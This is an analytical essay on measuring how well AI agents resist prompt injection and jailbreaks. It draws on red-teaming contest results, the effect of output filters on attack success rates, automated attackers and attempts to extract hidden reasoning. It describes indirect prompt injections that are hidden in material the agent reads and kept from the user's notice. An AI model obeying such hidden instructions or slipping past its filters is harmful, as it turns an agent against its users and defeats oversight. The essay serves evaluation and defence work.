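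A second contest, in late 2025, focused on instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. To win, an attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 8,648 of 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI later used this contest's scenarios to test GPT-Red and GPT-5.6.

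The gap between those two models is large, and they faced the same contest. But even the most robust model, at 0.5%, would have failed about 100 times if contestants had divided their attempts evenly, with about 21,000 against each model.

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest. The similar rates don't show that agents made no progress during 2025, because the later contest had different tasks and required the attacker to hide the attack. The rate also depends on who takes part, since beginners lower it and people who copy a working attack raise it.

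In the first contest, a model's robustness had little connection to its size, general ability or how long it reasoned. Something other than scale therefore explains much of the difference between models released at around the same time. Safety training is an obvious candidate, but developers publish too little about it for the contest results to show whether adversarial training was responsible.

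Gray Swan, which runs the platform for these contests, began a new one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the platform opened in 2024, skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. He says the developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Fredrikson sells security testing to these developers, so he isn't neutral, though he also has a commercial reason to stress how vulnerable the models remain.

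He also says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A falling success rate could therefore partly reflect weaker contestants. Automated attackers may make up for the shortage. Anthropic's Anvil, which is built on Claude, found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 pairings of a test question with a safety classifier and tied in the other, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

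### What deployed models can show

A deployed model usually has filters around it, and these can change without any change to the model. Claude Fable 5, for instance, launched with separate classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests, as Anthropic describes. Roughly speaking, an attack on such a system succeeds only if two things go wrong:

success rate = (share of attacks on which the model fails) × (share of those failures that the filters miss)

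Suppose a model fails on 10% of attacks and its filters miss half of those failures, so the observed success rate is 5%. If the company improves the filters so that they miss only a tenth of the failures, the rate falls to 1%, although the model is as easy to fool as before. Someone who sees only these two rates could easily attribute the drop to the model's training.

Filters can have effects this large. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a single jailbreak that works on many different questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests. An updated version was about as robust in tests with synthetic attacks and increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

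The simplest way to separate the model's contribution from that of its filters is to test it with the filters switched off. OpenAI did this in the competition scenarios, so better filters can't explain GPT-5.6's low failure rate there. A company can also measure the filters' contribution by testing the same model with and without them. 智东西 reports that when Anthropic did this on a set of cyberattack tasks, the safeguards raised the cost of an attack by up to 28 times. Outsiders can rarely run either test, because public products normally come with their filters on. The models in Gray Swan's public contests also have their guardrails in place.

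Attackers in real traffic also change, which further complicates the evidence. They share methods that work, give up on models that resist them and lose their accounts. Anthropic tracked attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning while it improved the classifiers meant to prevent them. In real traffic, the success rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1. The company made other improvements at the same time and doesn't attribute the whole fall to its work with the automated attacker.

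The same figures are another reason to distrust fixed tests. When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got past the classifiers fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, while real attackers still succeeded 8.1% of the time on Opus 5. The two measurements may not cover exactly the same versions, but one would expect attackers who can adapt to succeed more often.

Model size and general ability are harder to separate from training, because a company can't switch them off. One option is to compare gains across kinds of attack. If GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection better mainly because it is more capable, it should have improved about as much on attacks that GPT-Red rarely practised, such as those carried out over long conversations. If it improved mostly on the kinds of attack in its training, training is the more likely cause. This comparison is imperfect, because capability may help more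 against some kinds of attack than others.

A company could also check whether robustness rises steadily as adversarial training gets stronger. OpenAI used a stronger attacker for each successive model from GPT-5.2 onwards, and resistance in the competition scenarios rose with every version tested, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. This is consistent with stronger attackers producing more robust models, but the models also became more capable with each release, which could also explain the rise. Separating the two explanations would take a controlled comparison between copies of one unfinished production model.

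Observing production models is a much better way to find failures than to explain success. One working attack proves that a system is vulnerable, however the developer trained it, and the contests have produced tens of thousands of them. A low failure rate has many possible causes, and the public evidence seldom shows which one was responsible.
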